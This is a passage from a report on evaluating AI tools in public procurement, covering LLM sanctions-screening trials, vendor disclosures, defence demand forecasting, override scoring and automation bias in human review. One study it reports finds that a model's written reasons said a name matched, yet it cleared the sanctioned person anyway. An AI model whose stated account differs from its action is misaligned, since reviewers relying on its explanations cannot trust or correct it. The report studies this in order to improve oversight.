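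Another language model wrote the variants and near matches, and people reviewed them. All the names and addresses came from ten countries that mostly use the Roman alphabet, and the data included no names of individuals, so the study did not cover the transliterated Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Persian names that are common on the lists. Half the pairs were true matches, a far higher share than a buyer would see in practice.

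Huyut (2026), who works at a Turkish bank, tested harder names in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* Huyut created 12,200 fictional customers, 1,200 of whom represented people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. Some had Turkish spellings of Arabic names or small discrepancies in their dates of birth. Ordinary matching software raised the alerts, and three language models decided which to clear under a written policy. The policy allowed them to clear a customer whose date of birth clearly conflicted with the list, or whose name was really a different name. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that applied the date test exactly but could not judge names.

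| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared, of 1,097 | Innocent customers sent for investigation, of 1,653 | Commonest cause of wrong clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0 | 298 | None |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 21 | 206 | Treated small date discrepancies as conflicts |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 24 | 86 | Cleared people despite its own assessment that they might match |
| gemma-4-31b | 17 | 7 | Treated variant spellings as different names |

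The Gemma model cut unnecessary investigations by 98 percent, but it let through 17 sanctioned people whom the rule would have stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a miss is, and for a bank each miss is a legal breach.

The matching software that raised the alerts caused more misses than any of the models. It failed to raise an alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, and found only 69 percent of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. The models reviewed only the alerts, so they couldn't correct these misses. Counting only the model's errors would give a miss rate of about 2 percent, but the whole system missed more than 8 percent. A buyer should therefore test the whole system.

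Huyut also nearly reported the wrong conclusion. He had decided in advance that a model was safe enough if its miss rate was no more than two percentage points above the rule's, and all three models passed. He then asked why the rule had missed anybody, since it should have made no mistakes on this data. The program that generated the customers had wrongly given 21 listed people dates of birth that conflicted with the list, so the rule was right to clear them, but they were counted as misses. Without those 21, the results no longer showed that any model met the standard.

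Two of the faulty cases had appeared in an earlier trial run, where Huyut saw the rule's misses but did not investigate them. An agency that plants known problem cases can also include faulty ones, for instance by listing an exclusion that has since expired. Before trusting the scores, it should find the cause of any error made by a method that ought to be perfect.

The models beat conventional software at some tasks, but neither study included human analysts, so the results don't show whether the models would beat a careful person.

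### Which work suits a machine

Once Huyut had corrected the data, the simple rule made no errors on dates, as one would expect of a fixed comparison. Software can compare two dates or two identifiers ten thousand times without losing accuracy. It is probably also more thorough, because it can open all of a contractor's reviews when an officer has time for only a dozen, provided it reports the ones it failed to open.

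Language models are a poor choice for these fixed comparisons. In Huyut's test, they described the date of birth correctly in 98.3 to 98.5 percent of 7,383 alerts, so each model made more than a hundred incorrect statements about something a one-line rule gets right. A test of a tool that writes summaries should therefore check each statement against the records and look for important records that the summary leaves out.

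The written reasons can be sound even when the decision is wrong. The qwen model usually identified the name as a variant and the date as compatible, but still cleared the person. A reviewer who read only the explanation would have found nothing wrong with it. A simple software check can catch this by comparing the model's stated findings with its decision.

Every kind of software in these studies has difficulty with ambiguous identities. Conventional matching can't distinguish a respelled surname from a different one, so it sends both to a person. Language models make the distinction far more often but sometimes get it wrong. Related companies are also hard to match because a parent and its subsidiary may have entirely different names. Huyut cites Gupta (2026), who found that the main obstacle in these cases is getting the related company onto the list of candidates.

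People resolve many of these cases with context that isn't in the database fields, such as a news story or a phone call. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) argues that language models can now use some of this context after the name match, and that false positives are less of a burden if no person has to read them. But the people a model wrongly clears are also among the alerts nobody reads. Huyut recommends that reviewers draw their samples from the alerts a model has cleared, not from those it has passed on.

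Huyut suggests using a fixed rule to compare the dates and a model to judge only the names, but he did not test that combination. Under a similar division in vendor screening, simple code would check identifiers and exclusion dates, a model would suggest which reviews to read, and an officer would decide whether a flood excuses a late delivery. An agency would still have to test the whole combination, because errors can arise when one part passes its results to the next.

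### A result belongs to one version

Suppose the hospital agency's bot passes its test in March, and in May the supplier replaces the language model that writes the summaries. The March result then applies to software the agency no longer uses. Huyut warns that the models behind an online service can change, and a buyer may not notice, because the login page and product name stay the same.

A change elsewhere in the system can matter as much. When Huyut added a second search method to find more of the listed people, the simple rule's miss rate rose from 1.8 to 3.5 percent, although the rule itself had not changed. The rule dismissed some of the new alerts because the names did not look similar enough. Settings matter too. In Allen and Hatfield's test, raising the score required for a match made conventional software miss many more true matches but hardly affected the language models.

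Homeland Security planned to let each agency choose how much weight to give criteria such as cost control before the software gathered reviews, according to FedScoop's *DHS advances AI project improving use of contractor past performance data*. That is convenient for buyers, but one agency's test is weak evidence of how well the tool works with another agency's settings.

The test report should record the software version, any model it uses and the model's instructions, the matching threshold, the data sources and the date. After a change to the tool, the agency can rerun it on saved copies of the same records and compare the output with the settled answers, which took the most work to produce. The agency should not share those answers with the tool's supplier, who could tune the tool to match them. Saved copies won't reveal a broken connection to a live website, so the agency also needs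 to use the tool to check a few known vendors on the live sites.

### What vendors disclose about their own tools

Buyers often ask the vendor for accuracy figures instead of testing the tool themselves. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined what vendors provide when governments ask for information. The study covered 39 completed FactSheets. A FactSheet is a form with 23 open questions that the GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly state and local governments, asks AI vendors to fill in. Two researchers scored the answers separately and settled their differences by discussion. The study also included interviews with 19 vendors and public officials.

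Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 gave no performance results. Eighteen of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Other vendors gave a number that a buyer could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and none reported a test on publicly available data. The sample covers many kinds of AI sold to local governments, so it doesn't show how often sellers of vendor-screening tools disclose performance results.

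Vendors have reason to say little on the forms, because the coalition publishes many of them in a searchable registry where competitors can read them. Several vendors also told the researchers they saw the form as a chance to attract customers. One answered the question about performance with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". The coalition's review mainly checks whether the forms are complete, not whether the answers are accurate.

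Even an honest, detailed disclosure describes a test the vendor ran on its own data. A company might report 98 percent accuracy in matching large US firms, while the hospital agency might buy mostly from small importers whose names appear in three spellings. Kuehnert and colleagues found that the forms work better as the start of a conversation. A buyer who reads "90% accuracy" can ask how many cases the vendor tested, what share of them were real problems, how many of those the tool missed, and which version was tested.

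Federal agencies may struggle to judge the answers. GAO found that they have limited access to data scientists and other experts who can assess how AI systems perform, and that they don't systematically collect or share lessons from earlier purchases (Collins, 2026, *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report*). Agencies' use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Testing a vendor-screening tool requires some statistical advice on the sample, but most of the work is looking up vendors and reading their records, which contract specialists already know how to do.

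## Forecasting demand and deciding when to override the forecast

An agency can compare a demand forecast with what people later ordered or used, whereas it needs a third reviewer to settle whether a screening tool was right about a vendor. Officials often change forecasts, sometimes because they have information that the software lacks, such as the opening date of a new clinic. An override is a recorded decision to use a different figure from the software's. The agency can judge an override as it judges the forecast, by how close the new figure came to the actual one.

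### From demand history to an order

The hospital agency expects to use 100,000 boxes of gloves next quarter, but that doesn't mean it should order 100,000. Its software adds up past use by month or quarter and projects the totals forward, allowing for patterns such as the flu season. An analyst can then adjust the result. Next, the agency adds safety stock, the extra it holds in case the forecast is too low, and subtracts what it already has:

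safety stock = z × σ

order = forecast + safety stock − stock on hand − stock already on order

Here σ is the standard deviation of past forecast errors, and z depends on how sure the agency wants to be of not running out. If the errors follow a bell curve, a z of 1.645 gives a 95 percent chance of having enough. If the standard deviation is 8,000 boxes, the safety stock is about 13,200. With 30,000 boxes in the warehouse and none on order, the agency should buy 83,200.

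This assumes that the gloves arrive before the quarter starts. If the agency had to order a year's supply in advance, the errors of four quarters would accumulate. If those errors were independent, the standard deviation of their total would be twice that of one quarter's error, and the safety stock would double. Long waits are normal in defence. According to Bella's *Transforming defense logistics planning* (2026), vendors take more than six months to deliver 70 percent of the items stocked by DLA, the military's supply agency. Adarryl Roberts, DLA's chief information officer, says in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) that some weapon parts take two to five years.

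DLA follows similar steps on a much larger scale, according to Accenture's report to the agency, *AI Demand Forecasting* (2019). Every month, its software produces a statistical forecast for each item from past orders. Some customers, such as Army depots and Navy shipyards, submit their own forecasts based on planned maintenance. DLA's planners compare the two and try to agree on a figure with the customer. Supply planning then turns the forecast into purchase requests, and buyers turn those into contracts.

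A process like this makes it easy to add the same caution twice. A supply manager who worries about running out might raise the glove forecast to 110,000, and the software would then add 13,200 boxes of safety stock. A manager who wants more protection should raise the safety stock, where everyone can see it, and override the forecast only because of a fact about demand, so that it remains the best estimate of use.

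### Why rare demand is hard to predict

Demand for gloves is fairly easy to forecast because hospitals use them every day. About 80 percent of DLA's five million items average no orders in a year, according to Bella.

Suppose depots order a certain part once a year, twelve at a time, in a month that nobody can predict. A forecast of one a month gets the year's total right, but in eleven months it is too high by one and in the other it is too low by eleven, so its errors add up to 22. A forecast of zero every month has a total error of only 12. By that measure the zero forecast is better, though an agency that followed it would never buy the part.

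For such a part, it is more useful to estimate the chance that someone will order one before a replacement could arrive. If orders come at random, once a year on average, the chance of at least one in the next six months is about 39 percent. Whether that justifies keeping twelve on the shelf depends on how serious a shortage would be.

Ordering habits can also make steady demand look irregular. Bella imagines an Army that uses ten widgets a week but orders 130 at a time, once a quarter. DLA would see four large orders a year with nothing in between. Planners call this the bullwhip effect, because the swings grow as orders pass up the supply chain. The Army has started sharing its internal usage figures for parts of the Bradley Fighting Vehicle. In simulations, using these figures raised forecast accuracy by 8 percent for fast-moving items, but forecasts for almost 80 percent of items did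 not improve.

### Measuring accuracy and bias

Two measures summarise how a set of forecasts turned out:

accuracy = 1 − (total absolute error ÷ total actual demand)

bias = (total forecast − total actual demand) ÷ total actual demand

An absolute error is the size of the miss, whether high or low. A positive bias means that forecasts were too high overall.

| Part | Actual demand | Forecast | Error | Absolute error |
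|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | −10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 | +10 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 5 | +5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **110** | **115** | **+5** | **25** |

Accuracy is 1 − 25 ÷ 110, or 77.3 percent, and bias is 5 ÷ 110, or +4.5 percent. Both look respectable even though the forecast for part B was twice the actual demand, an error of 100 percent. Part A makes up most of the demand, so it dominates the accuracy figure, and its shortfall cancels out B's excess in the bias figure. Part C's percentage error is undefined because its actual demand was zero. An agency therefore has to look at individual items as well as the totals, especially essential items.

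Suppose a planner hears that a depot has postponed some work and cuts the forecast for part B from 20 to 12. The total absolute error falls from 25 to 17, and accuracy rises by 7.3 points to 84.5 percent. Bias moves to −2.7 percent, so the forecasts are now slightly low overall. A single gain could be luck, so the agency can conclude that the planner's overrides help only if they improve accuracy over many forecasts.

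DLA has used a different formula, which divides the error by the forecast or the actual demand, whichever is larger. If a depot forecasts four parts and orders one, the error is three, and DLA's formula gives an accuracy of 25 percent, while the formula above gives −200 percent. DLA's version can't fall below zero, so it penalizes forecasts that are far too high much less. Two accuracy figures are comparable only if they come from the same formula.

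### The Army's 20 percent

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Reliability of Army Spare Parts Forecasts* (2023) examined how well the Army predicted the parts it would order from DLA for overhauling tanks, helicopters and other equipment. The Army produced these forecasts itself rather than taking them from DLA's statistical models. Army staff enter the planned work into a computer system, which multiplies the number of overhauls by the parts each one usually needs. For example, if a depot plans ten overhauls and replaces a part in half of them, the system forecasts five. It then subtracts any spares the depot already has.

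In fiscal year 2021, the accuracy of these forecasts averaged 20 percent by DLA's formula. The Army overstated its needs for some parts by $202 million and ordered $148 million of parts that it had not forecast. These errors totaled $350 million, more than the $284 million of parts it actually ordered. By the ordinary formula, accuracy was about −23 percent. A forecast of zero for every part would have scored better, although it would have been useless for planning.

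The other services did no better, according to DLA data that the DoD Inspector General analysed but did not audit. They overstated some forecasts by $767 million and ordered $355 million in parts they had not forecast. The Air Force accounted for nearly all of both amounts. DLA reported a forecast accuracy of 20 percent for all the services together.

The way DLA calculated the 20 percent may have made some forecasts look worse than they were. In the audit's example, DLA compared a forecast for April through June with orders from June through August. A depot's forecast could therefore look less accurate because its needs changed between spring and summer, even if it predicted spring demand correctly.

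The calculation also measures orders rather than needs. The Corpus Christi depot forecast that it would need 162 spindle bearing assemblies, a safety-critical part of the Blackhawk helicopter's rotor. It ordered none, which depot staff told the auditors was because DLA had none in stock. The depot instead built about 117 that year from smaller parts, which staff estimated cost an extra $2.8 million. Measured against those 117 rather than the zero orders, the forecast was 72 percent accurate by DLA's formula. A statistical model that used only the order history would have recorded no demand for the part.

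The Army accepted the recommendations but rejected the findings, arguing that they did not allow enough for changes outside the forecasters' control. Such changes explain part of the error at Corpus Christi, which forecast a need for 283 protective sheaths for rotor blades but ordered 77. The Army had meanwhile cut its overhaul plans by 68 blades, each of which needs one sheath, and this accounts for about a third of the gap. The depot couldn't explain the rest. Its planning system updates constantly and doesn't keep the information behind earlier forecasts, so the auditors couldn't work out the causes either.

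### The parts list that multiplied by nine

At the Anniston depot in Alabama, the auditors found that a fault in a parts list had made the system multiply its forecast for a tank part, a shock absorber housing, by nine. The depot forecast a need for 415 housings in fiscal 2021 and ordered 232.

DLA had a check that could have caught this. When a new forecast differed from the agreed one by $50,000 a year, the depot had to justify the difference and a DLA planner had to approve it. Otherwise, DLA kept the previous month's figure. The housings triggered this check in nine months of the year, and DLA accepted the depot's explanation in seven of them. In April 2021, DLA staff rejected a forecast of 279 and went back to March's 267, but neither side had noticed the faulty list. Depot staff had only compared the forecast with the current figure in the planning system, which was the source of the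 error.

The Army acknowledged the fault in January 2022, after the auditors asked about it. Staff thought it dated from March 2019. They found that it had affected 32 other items on the same production order, for a total overstatement of $7.4 million, and corrected all of those forecasts through December 2024. DLA canceled a purchase request worth $40,810 but had already bought $517,831 too much of another item.

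The hospital agency would need to do the same if faulty data made its glove forecast wrong. Correcting the 100,000 figure would fix only one order. The supply chain director would also have to correct the data, find the other forecasts that used it, and cancel any affected orders that could still be canceled. The director would need to act quickly, because more unneeded stock would accumulate with each month of delay.

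### Machine learning against DLA's established models

The Army audit compared forecasts with orders, so we can't tell from it whether a better model would have helped. Two trials for DLA addressed that question by comparing models.

In *Forecasting Parts Demand Using Service Data and Machine Learning*, Posadas, Kruger and colleagues (2020) at LMI, a consulting organisation, tried a range of machine learning methods on maintenance records for the Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter. They forecast demand for a generator component that was among the main causes of grounded aircraft. The new models did not improve on the Defense Logistics Agency's established ones, so LMI decided there was no need to write the business case it had planned.

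The best machine learning model consistently predicted too few parts, probably because most days had no orders. As with the part that depots order once a year, a model can then keep its average error low by predicting close to zero. The generator component was also an easier test than most, because other parts of the aircraft had even fewer orders to learn from.

Posadas and colleagues got better results when they used machine learning to predict maintenance events, which are more common than orders for any one part. They suggested forecasting repairs first and then working out which parts those repairs would need, but left the second step to further research. They also recommended LMI's own simulation software, which is a reason to want independent evidence before buying it.

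Accenture's trial, which finished in September 2019, was more encouraging. Its software chose and combined up to nine forecasting models for each item. In a simulation using past data on about 48,000 items, this reduced the value of over-forecasts by $102 million a year without increasing the risk of under-forecasts. Bella adds that average accuracy rose by 3.5 percent. DLA doesn't buy everything it forecasts, so reducing over-forecasts by $102 million would not necessarily save that much money.

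The software did not help with items with extremely sparse demand, which agrees with LMI's result. Accenture also found that several simple methods without AI could improve on DLA's existing forecasts. As with name matching, an agency should therefore test simple methods too.

The simplest forecasting method is to assume that past demand will repeat itself. Bella reports, from DLA's review of fiscal year 2024, that this "naïve" forecast was 50 percent accurate, three points better than the forecast DLA published. He also reports that DLA's forecasts ran 15 percent too high. This doesn't prove that DLA's models are bad, because its final forecast can combine the models' output with customers' figures and planners' changes, and the comparison can't show which of these made the forecast less accurate.

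DLA's most advanced project predicts vendors' delivery times rather than demand. It uses ten years of purchasing records and a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. In March 2025, DLA changed 165,000 of the delivery times in its planning system based on the model's predictions. DLA estimated that the changes would reduce the average error by 32 days and buyers' workload by 5 percent.

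DLA did not accept every delivery time the model recommended. Bella describes "countless late night phone calls" and exceptions for people who weren't convinced. For each of these overrides, DLA can now compare the model's date and the human's date with the day the goods arrived, but Bella gives no such comparison. He also writes that in July 2025 DLA restarted its demand forecasting project from 2019, but he reports only the old simulation results. His paper came out in March 2026 but already existed by September 2025, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *Machine learning has potential to revolutionize agency’s planning processes* (2025), so newer results may exist.

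### Whether people improve a model's forecast

Judging an override also requires comparing the model's forecast with the person's forecast for the same item and period. The Army's 20 percent figure doesn't allow this comparison because it doesn't measure how a model would have done on those parts.

The evidence from US defence mostly favours the models. In a June 2020 memo described by the DoD Inspector General, senior Pentagon officials wrote that DLA's models, using past demand, were more accurate than the services' forecasts, though they still considered the services' input important. According to Bella, DLA's own measure shows that customers' input adds value to only 25 percent of the statistical forecasts. The input in those cases could be valuable, since a depot may know about a new overhaul programme that doesn't show up in the order history, but it is hard to identify those cases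 in advance.

Field studies in business give some guidance. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies whose planners routinely adjusted the software's figures. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which were more often in the wrong direction.

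A planner who makes a large change to a forecast usually has a reason, such as a lost customer, while small changes may be little more than tinkering. Upward changes seem to be too optimistic. Public agencies also tend to forecast too high, though more often because they fear running out. DLA staff told the inspector general that they saw a bias toward over-forecasting spare parts.

In *Do Experts' Adjustments on Model-Based SKU-Level Forecasts Improve Forecast Quality?*, Franses and Legerstee (2010) found that experts' forecasts at a pharmaceutical company were at best as good as the model's and often worse. They suggested that the experts gave their own judgment too much weight. If so, an agency could try moving the forecast only halfway to the planner's figure and check whether the result is more accurate.

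Neither study covered government spare parts, and a planner who adjusts the forecast for a popular medicine gets far more feedback than one who handles a part that depots order once a year. The pattern is still a sensible starting point, so planners should leave small differences alone and give a specific reason for raising a forecast.

### The 85 percent goal

Under an initiative called "Drive to 85", the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) promised "85% accurate demand forecasts for weapon systems" by the end of fiscal year 2026 (September 30, 2026), according to its *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 DLA Annual Report*. The deadline has passed, and DLA does not appear to have published the result. DVIDS's *DLA Distribution hosts DLA director for Annual Operating Plan review* reports that DLA tracks progress on its goals in an internal dashboard called Vector, so it probably has a figure.

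It isn't clear what the 85 percent measures. *DLA Troop Support begins journey to predictive data with AI integration* (Swank, 2026) describes the target as 85 percent "planned support accuracy" for the services. Neither version comes with a formula. The difference could matter a great deal, because an agency with excess stock can fill nearly every order while forecasting badly.

Bella's figures imply that DLA's published forecast was about 47 percent accurate in fiscal 2024. Reaching 85 percent two years later would be a remarkable improvement if both figures were calculated the same way for the same range of parts, but less so if the new one came from a more lenient formula or covered only parts with regular demand. For the result to be meaningful, DLA would have to publish the formula, the list of items, and the naïve forecast's score on the same items. MeriTalk reports that in October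 2026 Roberts was still describing work to prepare DLA's data for predictive analytics.

### Britain's pandemic stockpile

In a health emergency, past demand is a poor guide to what will be needed, and a shortage can kill people. Britain faced this problem in 2020, when the government planned for a reasonable worst case and bought masks, gowns and gloves while other countries were trying to buy them too. In its accounts for 2020–21, the Department of Health and Social Care reported buying about £12.1 billion of protective equipment and writing down its value by £8.7 billion.

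| Reason for the reduction | Amount |
|---|---|
| Market prices had fallen since the purchase | £4.7 billion |
| Equipment was unsuitable for health and social care | £2.6 billion |
| The department had more than it expected to need | £0.75 billion |
| Equipment was defective or otherwise unusable | £0.67 billion |

Only £0.75 billion, about 9 percent of the total, was directly due to buying too much. A better demand forecast would not have made defective masks usable, but it might have reduced the loss from falling prices, since a smaller order at the peak of the market would have left less stock to lose value.

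An official who had overridden the worst-case plan in April 2020 and ordered half as much might have looked wise a year later, but the same decision could have left nurses without masks if the epidemic had gone differently. Judging an emergency order only by its outcome is therefore unfair. The agency should also ask whether the official used the information available at the time, and whether the agency could have bought in stages, with a date for reviewing the plan before each new order.

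### Who answers for a surplus or a shortage

The US military services forecast which parts they will need, but DLA buys and stores them. A depot that asks for too many parts gets protection from shortages, while DLA's fund pays for the surplus. The 2020 memo includes a complaint about services that asked DLA to stock parts and then did not order them.

Nobody was clearly answerable for the accuracy of the Army's forecasts. The Army did not track the causes of its forecast errors and had no accuracy goal. Some of its staff told the auditors they did not know what score would count as good. The Pentagon office that oversees supply planning did not monitor the services' accuracy either, and the Defense Logistics Agency could not say how much of its surplus came from the Army's forecasts. The Defense Department agreed to set goals, track causes and train staff, with deadlines running into 2026.

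The hospital agency has divided the main duties between its supply chain director and its supply manager, but it should also decide in advance who answers for the other causes of a surplus or shortage. A hospital should answer for failing to report a change in its plans, such as closing a ward, and the contracting officer should answer for avoidable delay between the request and the order.

Corpus Christi had been forecasting a need for spindle bearing assemblies since fiscal 2018. DLA awarded its first two contracts in September 2019 and received the parts nearly two years later. It blamed acquisition, engineering and manufacturing problems. A more accurate forecast would not have solved these, though such a delay is easy to mistake for a forecasting failure.

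The agency could also charge hospitals for gloves they request but don't use. That would discourage inflated requests, but hospitals might respond by requesting too few and relying on emergency orders. If the agency does this, it should also charge for avoidable emergency orders.

### When a change needs a second signature

A second signature costs time, so the agency should save it for changes that could do serious harm. DLA's $50,000 threshold is a reasonable model for surpluses, but cheap, essential items need a separate rule, as they do in automated ordering. A planner can also stay below the threshold by making several smaller changes, so the agency should add up all the changes to an item since the last approval. The hospital agency could use rules like these, with thresholds that it adjusts as it gains experience:

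| Proposed change | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Less than 5 percent | Nobody; the analyst leaves the forecast alone unless it contains a known error |
| 5 percent or more, worth up to $50,000 a year | The hospital supply manager |
| More than $50,000 a year in total | The manager and a finance official |
| A cut of 5 percent or more to an item that patients can't do without | The manager and a senior nurse |
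| An urgent increase in an emergency | The manager alone, with a second signature within two working days |

The second person should check the reason for the change against its source. At Anniston, checking the parts list would have been more useful than another comparison of two figures from the same system. If a manager raises the glove forecast because a clinic is opening, the finance official can phone the clinic and ask when it opens.

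When the two people disagree, the plan still needs a forecast. DLA's rule was to keep the previous month's forecast. That works for a routine increase but could be dangerous for an essential item that is about to run out. For such an item, the agency might order the larger amount in stages and settle the disagreement before the second delivery.

### Scoring overrides afterwards

To score an override, the agency needs the model's original figure, the changed figure and the reason, all saved before the result is known. It then compares the two errors. Suppose the supply manager changed the glove forecast in four successive quarters:

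| Quarter | Model's forecast | Manager's forecast | Boxes used | Model's error | Manager's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 104,000 | 103,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 98,000 | 101,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 102,000 | 100,000 | 99,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 120,000 | 104,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| **Total** | **400,000** | **425,000** | **406,000** | **12,000** | **19,000** |

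The manager's forecast beat the model's in three of the four quarters, but one large error outweighed those gains. Over the year, the model was 97.0 percent accurate and the manager was 95.3 percent accurate. The manager's overrides also changed the bias from -1.5 percent to +4.7 percent. An agency that counted only how often overrides helped would have wrongly concluded that they improved accuracy over the year.

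The recorded reasons help explain the miss. If the manager added 20,000 boxes for a new clinic that opened three months late, the mistake was in the opening date, and the remedy is to confirm such dates before ordering. If the reason was "to be safe", the manager should have changed the safety stock instead of the forecast. Four quarters are too few to judge anyone. If each override had only an even chance of helping, at least three out of four would still help nearly a third of the time, but at least 15 out of 20 would help only about 2 percent of the time.

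The agency should group the scores by the size, direction and reason of the override, as well as by person. If, for example, its planners do well when they know about a closure but badly when they react to last month's figures, it can keep the first kind of override and stop the second. Measuring errors in dollars also helps, because an error of 1,000 boxes of gloves costs far less than an error of 1,000 ventilators.

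Shortages can distort the scores. If the manager cuts an order to 80,000 boxes and the hospitals run out, they will have used 80,000, and the override will look perfect. The agency therefore has to record the requests it couldn't fill and count them as demand.

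## Making human review effective

Decisions about vendors are harder to evaluate than a supply manager's overrides. If a contracting officer rejects a sound firm because of a screening report, nobody finds out how well it would have performed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is hard to prove when nobody knows the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal article, describes a similar difficulty in European law and concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. An agency that wants better evidence has to design its review process to produce it.

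### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer's signature is meaningful if the reviewer has the authority to refuse, enough time, the underlying evidence, the competence to judge it, and no reason to fear disagreeing. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four similar conditions: reviewers can change the outcome, know what is wrong and how to fix it, control their own actions, and want to prevent the harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to supervising AI programming tools, notes that this framework was presented without empirical validation. Still, a busy contracting office could plausibly fail to meet these conditions.

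Contracting officers have legal authority to disagree with a tool, but the software may act before they can use that authority. If it leaves a flagged firm off the comparison sheet, an officer has to notice the omission and put the firm back. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes the same fault in software reviews, where a reviewer can record a rejection that doesn't stop anything. An outside panel can lack authority too. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes how the UK exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's advisory group had no power to change how it used the algorithm.

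Reviewers run short of time when many files arrive together. A sample oversight plan in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), for software that scores job interviews, warns that bad scores may go unnoticed because reviewers have many applicants and little time. Contracting offices face the same pressure near the end of the fiscal year. Officers in a hurry also often miss the evidence, because they read the tool's memo and don't sign in to another website to see the records.

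Reviewers' competence can also fade gradually. A specialist who joined the Army after it deployed the DORA bot in 2020 may never have done a full responsibility check by hand, and so may not know what a complete set of records looks like. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, recommends scheduled practice without the machine.

The penalty for disagreeing can be informal. EDPS observes that people may not override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. An officer who clears a flagged firm that then fails can be blamed for the decision, while one who follows a wrong flag can say that the system recommended caution. Managers can reduce this imbalance by judging both officers on the evidence they had, but staff will trust them to do so only after seeing that a colleague's career wasn't harmed by a reasonable override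 that went wrong.

An agency can secure some of these conditions in its software contract, though a contract can't give staff more time. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, warn that oversight can be "technically present but practically unusable" because of a poor interface or time pressure. They suggest a clause that lets a person override every recommendation and requires the system to log both the recommendation and the final decision. They also suggest having typical users try the software in realistic scenarios before the agency accepts it. The proposal is conceptual and untested.

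### Ten minutes a file, or one

The workload that Saeed assumed for NIST's responsibility bot, 6,400 checks a year, gives a sense of how much time review needs:

6,400 checks × 10 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 1,067 hours

6,400 checks × 1 minute ÷ 60 ≈ 107 hours

The bot is designed to return six files for each vendor. A reviewer with one minute has ten seconds per file, which is hardly enough to open it, let alone compare the address with the offer or notice that a screenshot shows a sign-in page. Ten minutes allows 100 seconds per file, which is probably enough for a vendor with a clean record, but not for one like Calder Ridge, whose officer had to make phone calls.

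At $60 an hour, the ten-minute reviews cost about $64,000 a year and the one-minute reviews about $6,400. The longer reviews recover their extra cost if they prevent slightly more than one $50,000 supplier failure a year.

The work is manageable if enough people share it. Saeed estimates that about 50 staff carry out these checks, so 1,067 hours a year is about 21 hours each, or less than half an hour a week. He expects 40 to 60 transactions a day in the busiest quarter, July to September. Sixty ten-minute reviews take ten hours, which is 12 minutes each if 50 people share them but more than a full working day for one person. An agency that sends every file to a single senior official for approval will therefore get one-minute reviews on its busiest days, even if its policy requires longer ones.

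The true total could be higher. Saeed's other count is 18,000 to 21,000 vendor searches a year, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take 3,000 to 3,500 hours.

The 1,067 hours of review would also use up 44 percent of the 2,400 hours that NIST expected the bot to save. That estimate may already allow for some review, because replacing an hour's work with a five-minute bot run should save 55 minutes and Saeed claims only 45, but he doesn't explain the difference. If an agency cuts its staff by the full saving before allowing for review, nobody will have time to do it.

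### What experiments on automation bias found

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow a generic AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias without eliminating it, and concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. If contracting officers behave the same way, they will follow a risk score that is unfair to new firms as readily as a fair one, so the agency has to fix the score itself.

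Expertise doesn't reliably protect reviewers from being misled by an automated tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience.

The effort needed to correct a mistake also affects whether reviewers correct it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra work or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A form that takes one click to accept a result but a page of writing to reject it therefore discourages corrections.

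People also ignore correct advice from automated tools. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which both members of the American public and cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did this more often than they followed incorrect advice from an algorithm. Of the 1,592 members of the public, 9.0 percent followed incorrect advice, compared with 3.9 percent of the cadets. The cadets' training or experience may have made them less gullible, but it didn't seem to make them similarly better at accepting good advice. An agency that only warns its staff against trusting the tool could end up with officers who dismiss valid flags.

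Whether reviewers trust a tool too much or too little may depend on the task. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that research on automation bias has mostly involved diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, while research on people who ignore algorithms has mostly involved predictions, including the sales forecasts that planners override. By this reasoning, contracting officers are likely to trust an exclusions search too much when it finds nothing, and could trust a prediction that a vendor will deliver late too little. None of these experiments tested contracting officers, so an agency would have to measure both mistakes among its own staff.

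### Green's objection, and the child-welfare hotline

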